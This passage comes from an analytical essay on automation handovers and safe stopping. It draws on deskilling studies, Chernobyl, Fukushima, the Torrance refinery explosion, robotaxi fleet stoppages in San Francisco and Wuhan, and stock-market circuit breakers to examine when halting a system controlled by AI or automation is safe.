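Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. They have a point, because Jamieson and Skraaning's summary of their nuclear experiment gives no figure for return to manual control, the measure that matters for a takeover. But the critics are right about the students. Of the earlier experiments with professionals, only the one with air traffic controllers measured return to manual control, and it found no effect. The meta-analysis is good evidence that novices perform worse when automation fails, but the question is still open for experienced operators of real plants.

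Recent simulator studies use more realistic plants, but the participants are again mostly students. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues had 92 people run a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms (*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, 2024). Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and they had an hour's training. In the easiest of three scenarios, an automatic pressure controller failed and the participant had to work a nitrogen valve by hand. In the hardest, a temperature controller failed along with the manual control for the cooling water. A supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but they all kept responding to other alarms as well.

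Some of the problems came from poor screen design. One participant shut the plant down while trying to close a window, because the buttons for the two actions were the same blue. Participants with an unsorted list of alarms took longer to respond than those whose list showed the critical ones first. A company can fix these flaws cheaply, but they would not show up in a risk calculation that simply enters 0.1 for the operator.

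One group in the experiment had an AI system that suggested what to do. Several people did not notice its suggestions at first, and some skipped crucial steps while following it. When its advice seemed to conflict with the written procedure, they tended to stop using it. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 participants with and without such support. The support improved their performance and reduced their workload, but the researchers warn that it could also make people rely on it too much and lose awareness of the plant. Both studies show how novices cope with a failing plant, with or without help, but they provide little evidence about deskilling because neither took the AI away from people who had become used to it.

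Novices with an hour's training are a poor stand-in for an operator with 20 years' experience. They may be a somewhat better stand-in when the plant is at settings nobody has ever run by hand, although the experienced operator would still know what the valves do and which alarms matter. The NRC has tried to measure the gap between novices and professionals by running three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full simulator.

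Handovers can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to skill. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 papers on people working with automation. People were slower to resume control when they were busy with something else or felt no time pressure. When the machine was far more capable than they were, they sometimes felt they were contributing too little and intervened more often than necessary. In a column close to its limits, an unnecessary intervention could itself be the initiating event.

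### Endoscopists without their AI

None of these experiments followed skilled professionals through months of relying on a machine. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), comes closer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

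Four centres in Poland introduced the AI at the end of 2021, and afterwards their doctors did some colonoscopies with it and some without. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

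The fall in the detection rate may still not be deskilling. The study did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the centres introduced AI, or to examination with or without it. Doctors might have kept the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, which would lower the rate among the others. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but an observational study cannot rule these explanations out. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, so the doctors may have become less attentive without the AI rather than less able, which would be easier to reverse.

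The doctors' detection rate dropped by about a fifth. If that whole drop is real and plant operators' success rate would fall by the same proportion, an operator who used to succeed 90% of the time would succeed about 71% of the time and fail 29%. The column's risk would rise to 0.2 × 0.29 × 0.01 = 0.00058 accidents a year, almost three times what it was but still within the target. This is only a rough indication of scale, because detecting growths and controlling a column are very different jobs. It suggests that a modest loss of an old skill would use up much of the plant's margin of safety, but not all of it. The plant would miss the target only if the operator failed more than half the time, and a more likely cause of that is a situation for which the operator never had the skill.

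### Whether practice keeps the operator reliable

The psychologists Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank found in *Counteracting skill decay* (*Ergonomics*, 2014) that refresher training reduced the loss of skill. They taught people to run a simulated process, gave some of them one of four kinds of refresher after a break, and tested everyone again later. Practising the task itself was among the effective kinds. But the participants were learners, and the gaps between sessions were far shorter than the years an operator might go without running an automated column by hand. The final test also used a task they had already learned, so the experiment is evidence that practice reduces forgetting, but not that it prepares people for new settings.

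Companies face a similar problem with safety equipment, and they solve it by testing. A shutdown valve that has rusted open looks exactly like one that works until somebody tries to close it. If such hidden faults occur at a rate λ per year and the company tests the valve every T years, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly

p ≈ λT / 2

A valve that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average has λ = 0.02 per year. If it is tested every year, p is 0.01, the same as for the shutdown in the example, but if it is tested only every ten years, p rises to about 0.1, no better than the conventional figure for an operator. An operator who has gone ten years without a takeover is like the valve tested every ten years, except that nobody knows λ for a person.

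Drills like those proposed earlier, in which the plant switches the AI off, could measure the operator's reliability directly. To show with 95% confidence that its operators fail less than 1 time in 10, a plant would need 29 successful takeovers in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. For a crew of ten, that is about three drills each. Showing that they fail less than 1 time in 100 would take 299 successes in a row, and few plants could ever collect that many for a single column.

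## Reactors and refineries where stopping was not safe

In the column calculation, the automatic shutdown reduced the risk far more than the operator did, but that result assumes the column is safe once it has shut down. Official investigations of accidents at two nuclear plants and a refinery describe cases where stopping did not end the danger, although people tend to assume that pressing a stop button always will. No learned optimizer was involved in these accidents, but the danger came from the physics of stopping, which would be the same whether a person or an AI had chosen the settings.

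### The emergency shutdown at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it spun down. One of them pressed the emergency shutdown button. Nine seconds later, instruments showed pressure rising around the core, a sign that a fuel channel had burst. Two workers died that night and another 28 died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

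Soviet officials at first blamed the operators almost entirely. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency put much more weight on the reactor's design in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which reprints the findings of a Soviet commission that did the same.

A reactor's power depends on its reactivity, which is positive when the chain reaction is growing and negative when it is dying out. Operators reduce reactivity by lowering rods that absorb neutrons into the core. The cooling water absorbs neutrons too, and in this type of reactor, the RBMK, boiling some of it away leaves more neutrons to split uranium. More power therefore makes more steam, which can raise the power further. Other effects outweighed this feedback in normal running, but not that night, when the reactor was at low power with most of its rods withdrawn.

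The control rods were also flawed. Most had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so withdrawing a rod raised reactivity more than it would have with water in the graphite's place. The core was 7 metres high. When a rod was fully out, about 4.5 metres of graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom long before the absorber got there, so an emergency shutdown began by raising reactivity in the lower part of the core.

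This mattered only if many rods started from the top, as they did that night. The operators had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat, about a fifth of full power. At 00:28, while they were switching between control systems, the power collapsed to 30 megawatts. Xenon, a product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core and holding the power down, so the operators pulled out more rods to raise it. They got it back up to only 200 megawatts but decided to run the test anyway.

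The rules required the operators to shut the reactor down if the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly how many standard rods' worth of absorption remains in the core, fell below 15. A calculation made after the accident, from data recorded just before the test, gave 8. The operators probably did not know the margin was that low. The computer needed 10 to 15 minutes to work it out, its equipment stood about 50 metres from the control desk, and the automatic protection system did not use the figure. The operators thought the limit was there to keep the power evenly spread, and nobody had told them that a safe shutdown also depended on it.

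| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:28 | Power falls to about 30 megawatts |
| 01:03 | Operators steady the reactor at 200 megawatts |
| 01:22:30 | Margin is 8 rods, against a limit of 15 |
| 01:23:04 | Steam to the turbine stops and the test begins |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | Power has passed 530 megawatts and alarms show it rising too fast |
| 01:23:49 | Pressure rises around the core |

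The rods needed 18 seconds to travel all the way in, at about 0.4 metres a second. Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, the power had more than doubled. The rods would have moved about 1.2 metres by then, almost exactly the depth of the water column that the graphite was pushing out. They jammed about halfway down.

The Soviet commission judged that from about 00:30 pressing the emergency shutdown button would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. If it was right, the button had been dangerous for more than 50 minutes before anyone pressed it, and nothing in the control room showed this. By 1992 the advisory group thought that an automatic trip, which the operators had blocked, might well have destroyed the reactor half a minute sooner. In 1986 it had written that the trip would have saved the reactor.

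The operator may have pressed the button as a routine step rather than in desperation, since the plant's procedures listed it as an ordinary way to complete a planned shutdown. The commission could not establish why the operator pressed it, and found nothing in the earlier readings that required intervention.

The exact cause remains uncertain. The IAEA group calls the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", and thinks that the falling flow of coolant also added some reactivity. One Soviet institute calculated that the rods alone would not have damaged the fuel. The models were very sensitive to their starting assumptions. In one, changing the initial power distribution by up to 20% raised the estimated power after 6.5 seconds from 31 to 64 times the starting level. Whichever calculation is right, the button was not safe to rely on, because the flaw was real. Tests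 had revealed it in 1983, two and a half years before the accident, during the start-up of a Lithuanian reactor and of Chernobyl Unit 4 itself. The chief designer told the other plants that restrictions on withdrawing rods would follow, but they never did. Apparently, many people believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

After the Chernobyl accident, engineers developed a faster shutdown system that inserts its rods in 2.5 seconds. They also kept nearly all the control rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core and doubled the minimum reactivity margin to the equivalent of 30 rods. These limits on rod position and margin are more relevant to a learned optimizer than the faster shutdown. A score based on yield and energy does not keep an optimizer in states where shutdown works, so engineers have to make that an explicit limit. At Chernobyl, the operators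 could not readily see the margin and misunderstood it.

### Fukushima Daiichi after a successful shutdown

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan, and sensors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant detected the shaking. The three running reactors shut down automatically, as designed, but all three still melted down.

Fission leaves unstable fragments in the fuel that give off heat as they decay, and operators cannot stop this. Yoshida (2021), in *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat*, puts this decay heat at about 6.5% of operating power immediately after shutdown, 0.65% after eight hours and 0.065% after four months. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives about 2% after one hour and 1% after one day. WordDisk's *Decay heat* gives 0.4% after one day, which fits Yoshida's figures better.

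These small percentages still amount to a lot of heat, because reactors are very powerful. One that produces 1,000 megawatts of heat in normal running still produces 6.5 megawatts eight hours after it stops, enough to boil away about 10 tonnes of water an hour. Somebody has to keep replacing that water or carrying the heat away. HSE calls this an active protective action, and it needs equipment that keeps working.

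The earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and its diesel generators started automatically. The tsunami then wrecked much of the site, and the plant lost its own power too. The IAEA Director General's report on the accident describes the cooling systems for a reactor cut off from its turbine. Unit 1 had tanks of water that condensed the reactor's steam, and the condensed water flowed back to the reactor by gravity. The tanks held enough water for eight hours. In Units 2 and 3, steam from the reactor drove a pump designed to run for at least four hours.

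In Unit 3 that pump far exceeded its specification. According to the Government of Japan, it ran for more than 20 hours and stopped at 11:36 the next morning, possibly because the batteries that worked its valves had run down, although the reactor's own heat drove the pump. A second system started automatically an hour later and stopped at 2:42 on the morning of 13 March.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decay heat in Fukushima reactors* reports that TEPCO, the plant's owner, believed fuel had melted within a day of the earthquake. Hydrogen exploded in three of the reactor buildings, and the authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres. The automatic system had shut the reactors down within moments of the earthquake, but the government and TEPCO did not announce that the reactors had reached a "cold shutdown state" until 16 December, nine months later.

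Even before the tsunami, keeping the reactors safe took some skill. Unit 1's cooling started automatically and worked so fast that the operators had to stop it, because cooling the steel vessel too quickly could have damaged it. They then followed a procedure to control the cooling rate using half the system. This work was routine for a trained crew, and it began once the automatic shutdown was complete.

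The earthquake and tsunami that hit Fukushima Daiichi also affected four other nuclear plants along the coast. Every reactor running at those four plants shut down safely, so the Fukushima accident is not evidence that reactors cannot stop safely. Fukushima Daiichi lost the cooling that reactors need after a shutdown, which depended on electricity, water and people for much longer than the designers had provided for.

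### A refinery in Safe Park

The third halt was a standby mode called Safe Park. A unit at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, went into it automatically on 16 February 2015 and exploded 44 hours later. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) traces how this happened in its report, *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017).

The unit turned heavy oil into petrol by fluid catalytic cracking. Hot powdered catalyst breaks up the oil in a reactor and becomes coated with carbon. The catalyst then passes through a valve into a second vessel, the regenerator, where air burns the carbon off. The oil vapour goes to a distillation column. The regenerator's exhaust gas goes through an expander, which recovers some of its energy, and eventually through an electrostatic precipitator, which catches dust on charged plates. The precipitator sparks in normal operation,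 so oil vapour must not reach it.

The expander had begun to vibrate badly, and when the vibration reached a limit, the control system put the unit into Safe Park. This stopped the feed, closed the valves and sent steam into the reactor, but left hydrocarbons circulating in the column and the precipitator switched on. Two barriers were meant to keep the oil and air sides apart. Catalyst should have piled up on the closed valve and formed a plug, and the steam should have held the reactor at a higher pressure than the column, so that nothing could flow back.

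The plug never formed because abrasive catalyst had worn away about 100 square centimetres of the valve over six years, and the catalyst drained through it within minutes. ExxonMobil classed the valve as safety-critical and tested it periodically, but only by partly closing it to see whether it moved. Nobody checked whether it sealed, which it had to do only in Safe Park.

That left the steam. Staff wanted to open the expander and find out why it would not restart, so they reused a special permission engineers had written for a similar job in 2012. It set a minimum steam flow of 2,000 pounds (about 0.9 tonnes) an hour, but nobody had calculated that figure. One operator asked whether it should be much higher, and a supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it. In notes from the morning of the explosion, a manager asked whether the leaking valve invalidated the permission.

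By then steam was blowing out of a joint that workers had opened beside the expander. Supervisors had the main steam flow cut from about 9 tonnes an hour to 3.4 so that the workers could do the job safely. This was still well above the written minimum, but a leaking heat exchanger had let a light, volatile oil into the column and roughly doubled its pressure compared with 2012. The reactor's pressure fell below the column's, and oil vapour flowed back through the reactor and the worn valve towards the precipitator. When several workers' gas monitors went off at about 8:40, operators evacuated the area and raised the steam flow to 16 tonnes an hour, but the vapour had already passed the valve. The precipitator exploded at 8:48.

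Four contractors were hurt while running away and needed first aid. A large piece of debris landed on scaffolding around two tanks containing hydrofluoric acid, which can kill at very low concentrations. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California's motorists an estimated $2.4 billion in higher petrol prices, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*.

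The job in 2012 had gone well, with slightly less steam in the main flow than on the morning of the explosion. The catalyst plug had held that time, and the pressure in the column was lower. Whether the same halt was safe at nearly the same setting depended on the state of the plant, but the people in charge took the earlier success as proof that it would work again.

According to CSB, the staff relied on the valve's position and the steam flow when they should have monitored whether there was catalyst on the valve and whether the reactor's pressure exceeded the column's. A gauge comparing the two pressures would have shown the danger directly. ExxonMobil had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park but none for staying in it, so the staff had no rule for when to shut the unit down completely. The refinery's new owner later wrote one, checked the steam barrier and arranged for the precipitator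 to switch off when the main air blower stops, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*.

### When a plain kill switch would be dangerous

Gary Rathwell's *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants* uses the high-pressure polyethylene reactor described earlier to respond to some AI company leaders' suggestion that every AI system in industry should at least have a kill switch. If the digital control failed, the reactor could release its contents in a blast of the kind that had broken windows a mile away. But cutting everything off at once would probably have destroyed the ethylene compressor building and killed everyone in it.

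After a failure, the engineers' automatic sequences therefore took whichever action was safe for the plant's state, which could be reducing the pressure gradually, keeping the plant as it was or restarting circulation at high pressure.

Rathwell led such projects, so his account is first-hand, but it is one engineer's recollection, and he gives no figures for how often the sequences ran or failed. He concludes that regulating AI in plants is unnecessary because industry has long known how to run technology that its operators do not understand. The example only partly supports this. The sequences worked because engineers had determined beforehand which states the reactor could enter and what would be safe in each. A learned optimizer may take a plant into states that engineers did not anticipate.

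### The cost of stopping too readily

Investigators study the halts that go wrong, so a collection of their reports makes halting look more dangerous than it is. Automatic trips usually work. Many processes also fail safe without any help. A conveyor belt that loses power stops, and a heated tank with nothing reacting in it cools down. A plain stop button is the right fallback for equipment like this, because a complicated sequence would only add ways to fail.

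Stopping has drawbacks even where it works. ExxonMobil's staff kept the cracking unit in Safe Park partly because they could restart it sooner from there, and partly because they thought a complete shutdown, as an unusual operation, might put people at greater risk. They were wrong not to compare that risk with the risk of staying in Safe Park, but the worry was reasonable. Starting or stopping a plant takes it through temperatures and pressures where it spends little time, and involves more manual work than usual. The RBMK's designers wanted to avoid abrupt shutdowns because the reactors supplied a large share of the power on their grids. They provided for a complete shutdown only if the plant lost all power, and otherwise preferred to reduce output in a controlled way.

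A fair comparison has to count accidents per hour, because plants spend so little of their time starting up and shutting down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these periods take up 2% of a unit's hours and produce 20% of its accidents. The rate per hour, relative to normal running, is then

(0.20 ÷ 0.02) ÷ (0.80 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 12

An hour of starting up or shutting down would be about 12 times as dangerous as an hour of ordinary operation, even though most accidents happened in ordinary operation. If so, a monitoring system that halts the plant at every odd reading from the optimizer could do more harm than good. Halting is worthwhile when carrying on is riskier than stopping and later restarting. Switching back to simpler control may be safer than either.

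### What a halt needs

Before anyone shuts down a plant, somebody has to know which state is safe to move it to from its current operating point. In a simple plant, one safe state may cover every case. Where the safe state varies, engineers can simulate the shutdown from many operating points and restrict the optimizer to those from which it ends safely. But there are too many to test them all. The cooling controller tested on commercial buildings chose 12 settings, and trying just five values of each would give 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations. Engineers must therefore either keep the optimizer within a region small enough to check thoroughly, or have a separate program simulate a shutdown before each move and block the move if the shutdown would fail. Both options give up some of the optimizer's gains, and the second also depends on the simulator's accuracy. The disagreement between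 the Chernobyl calculations shows that simulations can be unreliable when a small error in the starting state makes a large difference to the result.

Stopping a plant safely also requires steps in the right order and enough time to complete them. Even in the column from the opening scene, if an operator shut off the steam but let the feed continue, the vessel would start to fill with liquid. If there are minutes to act, a person can follow a written procedure. In a polyethylene reactor, only a machine can act fast enough, and it must not depend on the failed AI for information about the plant's state.

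Finally, the plant has to stay safe until people can repair it or restart it. If the safe state depends on power, water or steam, the supplies must outlast the repair:

endurance of supplies > time to restore normal supplies

Unit 1 at Fukushima had eight hours of cooling water, but the earthquake and tsunami left it without power for days. The repair time is harder to estimate than the time a halted plant can stay safe, because whatever forced the halt may also delay the repair. Meanwhile, people need gauges that show whether each barrier is still holding, and a limit at which they must shut down further regardless of production. They also need to treat any work on the halted plant as a change to its safe state. At Torrance, a decision meant to protect the workers at the open joint removed the last barrier.

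## Robotaxi fleets that stop when in doubt

The reactors and the refinery had trained crews on site when they stopped. A robotaxi drives itself and carries only passengers. When it cannot continue, it has to stop itself, and its backup staff work in an office that may be hundreds of miles away. These stops happen on public streets, so they are much better documented than takeovers from learned controllers in chemical plants.

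### The minimal risk condition

*J3016* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out the standard vocabulary for automated driving. It defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. This is the road vehicle's version of a safe state. At what SAE calls Level 3, the driving system can ask a person to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person responds. At Level 4, where robotaxi companies place their cars, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. Designers of a Level 4 car may even prevent people from taking over, on the grounds that a takeover could make a crash more likely.

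SAE also distinguishes two jobs for people outside the car. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes in real time, which is a takeover. In remote assistance, a person only supplies information or advice, and the car continues to drive itself. In SAE's example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and an assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to go ahead. This takes far less skill than driving, but the car may stay where it is until somebody answers.

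The definition doesn't specify where a car must stop, so the shoulder, the depot and the lane it is already in would all qualify. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2022), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objected that this makes the requirement nearly meaningless. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can manage at the time, any system that can stop will always reach one. Smith proposed a minimum standard under which the car should stop outside the flow of traffic unless the road, or a vehicle fault outside the driving system, prevents it. A car whose driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic can stop in its lane and still meet this standard. If a car loses its sensors when it hits a deer and so cannot find the shoulder, stopping in its lane may be its best option, but Smith would count that as a failure of the driving system.

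### A pullover with a pedestrian underneath

After a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, moved out of traffic with a woman trapped beneath it. Moving out of traffic is normally the right thing to do after a collision.

A human driver in a Nissan had hit the pedestrian and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the car's software then wrongly classed the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent, the engineering consultancy that investigated the technical causes, described errors that led the car to keep moving when it should have made an emergency stop.

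Pulling over after a real side impact would have protected the passengers and the drivers behind, but with a person under the car, the only safe action was to stay still, even in a live lane. Smith's floor would not have helped, because it calls for pulling over in most cases. The right stopping place depended on what had just happened, which the software had misjudged. A human driver who had seen somebody land in front of the car would probably have got out to look before moving it.

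California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pullover. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and filed the firm's report with another state regulator (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff had planned to show officials a video of the dragging without pointing it out, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Regulators cannot correct a bad fallback rule if they do not know what the car did after it stopped.

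### The San Francisco power cut

The Cruise collision involved one car, but a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected a whole fleet. It darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had 829 cars driving in the area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., according to its filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) (Waymo, 2026).

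Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software also asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the confirmations worked well for most of the afternoon. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual. Answers slowed down, and some cars were left waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and had the cars park or return to their depots in waves. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

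The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, which leaves up to 64 in which someone had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion, so it is a poor measure of how many cars were waiting at dark traffic signals.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) shows the effects on other people more clearly. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew's route to a working fire. In seven incidents the cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The city did not report how the delay affected the ambulance's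 patient. It believes that many incidents went unrecorded because staff were too busy.

Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension prevented new rides but did not clear the cars already in the road.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo later attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. In at least four incidents, first responders moved stopped cars themselves, on a day when calls to the fire department were 58% above average. The power cut therefore overloaded the staff who advise the cars, the hotline staff and the emergency services.

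Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's changes fit that diagnosis. It added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. A letter from CPUC (2026) records that Waymo also told the agency's staff, at their request, how it protects riders during disruptions. San Francisco also wants to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet and that companies and city agencies test together.

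### Reserves sized for independent failures

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a well-staffed office can be overwhelmed. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each needs help about once an hour, which makes about 17 requests a minute. If 50 staff each handle one request a minute, they can handle about three times that many. When requests are independent, the number in any minute typically varies by about √17, or 4, so even an exceptionally busy minute brings only about 33.

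Now suppose that a power cut makes every car send one request within two minutes:

1,000 requests ÷ 50 requests a minute = 20 minutes

The last car waits for about 20 minutes, although the company has three times the staff it normally needs.

The cars that get through soon reach another dark signal. The office needs 20 minutes to serve the whole fleet once, so if each car drives for five minutes between requests, it then stands still for 15. Doubling the staff would shorten the cycle to 10 minutes, but the cars would still spend half of it waiting. Reducing the requests is more effective. If each car needed confirmation only once in 20 minutes of driving, the original 50 staff could just keep up. Marking a blackout region is therefore a sensible fix, but it works by removing some of the human checks in the conditions that prompted them.

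Real queues can be worse than those in this model. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that pictures of the power cut show some robotaxis blocking others. Answering a request from the car at the back doesn't help until the car in front has moved, so staff need to see the whole jam. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting requests are not good enough for that.

A shared reserve works only if most units don't need it at the same time. Safety engineers make the same assumption of independence when they multiply the failure probabilities of protection layers, and a single cause that affects every unit breaks it. Adding a few more people hardly helps, because the surge can be many times the normal load. A fleet is especially vulnerable because its cars run similar software and tend to respond to the same trouble in the same way. Chemical plants are less vulnerable, since each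 has its own operators. But if one vendor's update disabled its optimizers at 40 plants on the same night, all 40 crews would be phoning the same few engineers.

### Fleet-wide stops in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

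*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on the hundred days after the stop, gives the fullest explanation. It reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimum risk strategy", and they stopped where they were. Some were on the city's ring roads, where other vehicles hit them from behind. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours, unable to get help through the emergency button or the car's phone, until traffic police arrived. The police reported no injuries. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), by September the cars had returned only to some outlying districts and Baidu had still not published the cause. The lost connection is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

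If this account is correct, more staff would not have helped the cars in Wuhan, because the fault that stopped them also cut them off from the people who could advise them. In San Francisco, by contrast, remote staff were slow to respond. A draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June 2026, requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communications or remote assistance fail. The Chinese government has since issued the standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles*.

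Like a halted reactor, a car that has stopped safely still depends on a supply that must outlast the delay. After San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars idled in gridlock until some ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026) in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*.

Making the cars less hesitant also carries risk. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. These faults may be unrelated to the changes Waymo made after the power cut. But police had to direct traffic by hand at some of San Francisco's dark intersections that evening, and a car that crosses such an intersection without waiting for advice must be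 able to recognize an officer's signal to stop.

### The companies' safety record

The companies reply that their cars prevent crashes every day, while fleet-wide stops are rare. After the power cut, Waymo cited more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and a record of improving road safety. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in November 2026 that Apollo Go was about ten times as safe as human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). By then, Apollo Go's cars had driven more than 240 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel.

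These are the companies' own claims, but they deserve weight. Stopping when unsure probably contributes to a good crash record, and it is a sound default for a single car on an ordinary day. A city could reasonably accept an occasional jam if far fewer people were hurt on its roads.

However, a crash rate does not include an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late, and official reports may miss such cases too. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the UN's rules for automated driving, notes that companies need not report a car that reached its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place. An average over millions of ordinary miles also gives little idea of what happens on a day when every car stops. The harm from such a day could grow faster than the fleet, because the cars block each other and compete for the same helpers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises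 the case of an earthquake, in which hundreds of stopped cars could block rescuers.

A company could measure part of this risk in advance. On a quiet night, it could cut the remote link to some of its empty cars and count how many get out of traffic on their own. It could then send its remote staff a simulated surge of help requests from the whole fleet and time how long they take to answer the last one.

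## Market circuit breakers as a pause without a takeover

Stock exchanges stop all traders at once on purpose, whereas the robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan blocked the streets when they stopped together. Algorithms now do much of the trading on large exchanges, in fractions of a second. When prices collapse, the exchange pauses trading with a mechanism called a circuit breaker, rather than asking people to trade in the algorithms' place.

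A pause can help when sellers act faster than buyers can respond. An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. A large sale uses up the highest offers to buy and then moves on to lower ones, so the price falls. If sellers use up offers faster than new buyers arrive, the price can drop far below what many people would pay if they had a minute to think. A pause gives buyers time to make new offers and restore liquidity, which is what traders call a plentiful supply of waiting offers.

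### Stops for the market, a stock and a firm

The American market-wide breaker depends on the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives three thresholds, each measured from the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute pause, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Another 15-minute pause, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
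| 20% | Markets close for the rest of the day |

If the index closed at 6,000 the day before, the thresholds are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. All the stock and options exchanges stop trading at the same time, so traders cannot move their selling from one to another.

Single stocks have a separate mechanism called limit up-limit down. It uses the stock's average price over the past five minutes, the reference price, to set a band within which trades may take place:

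band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

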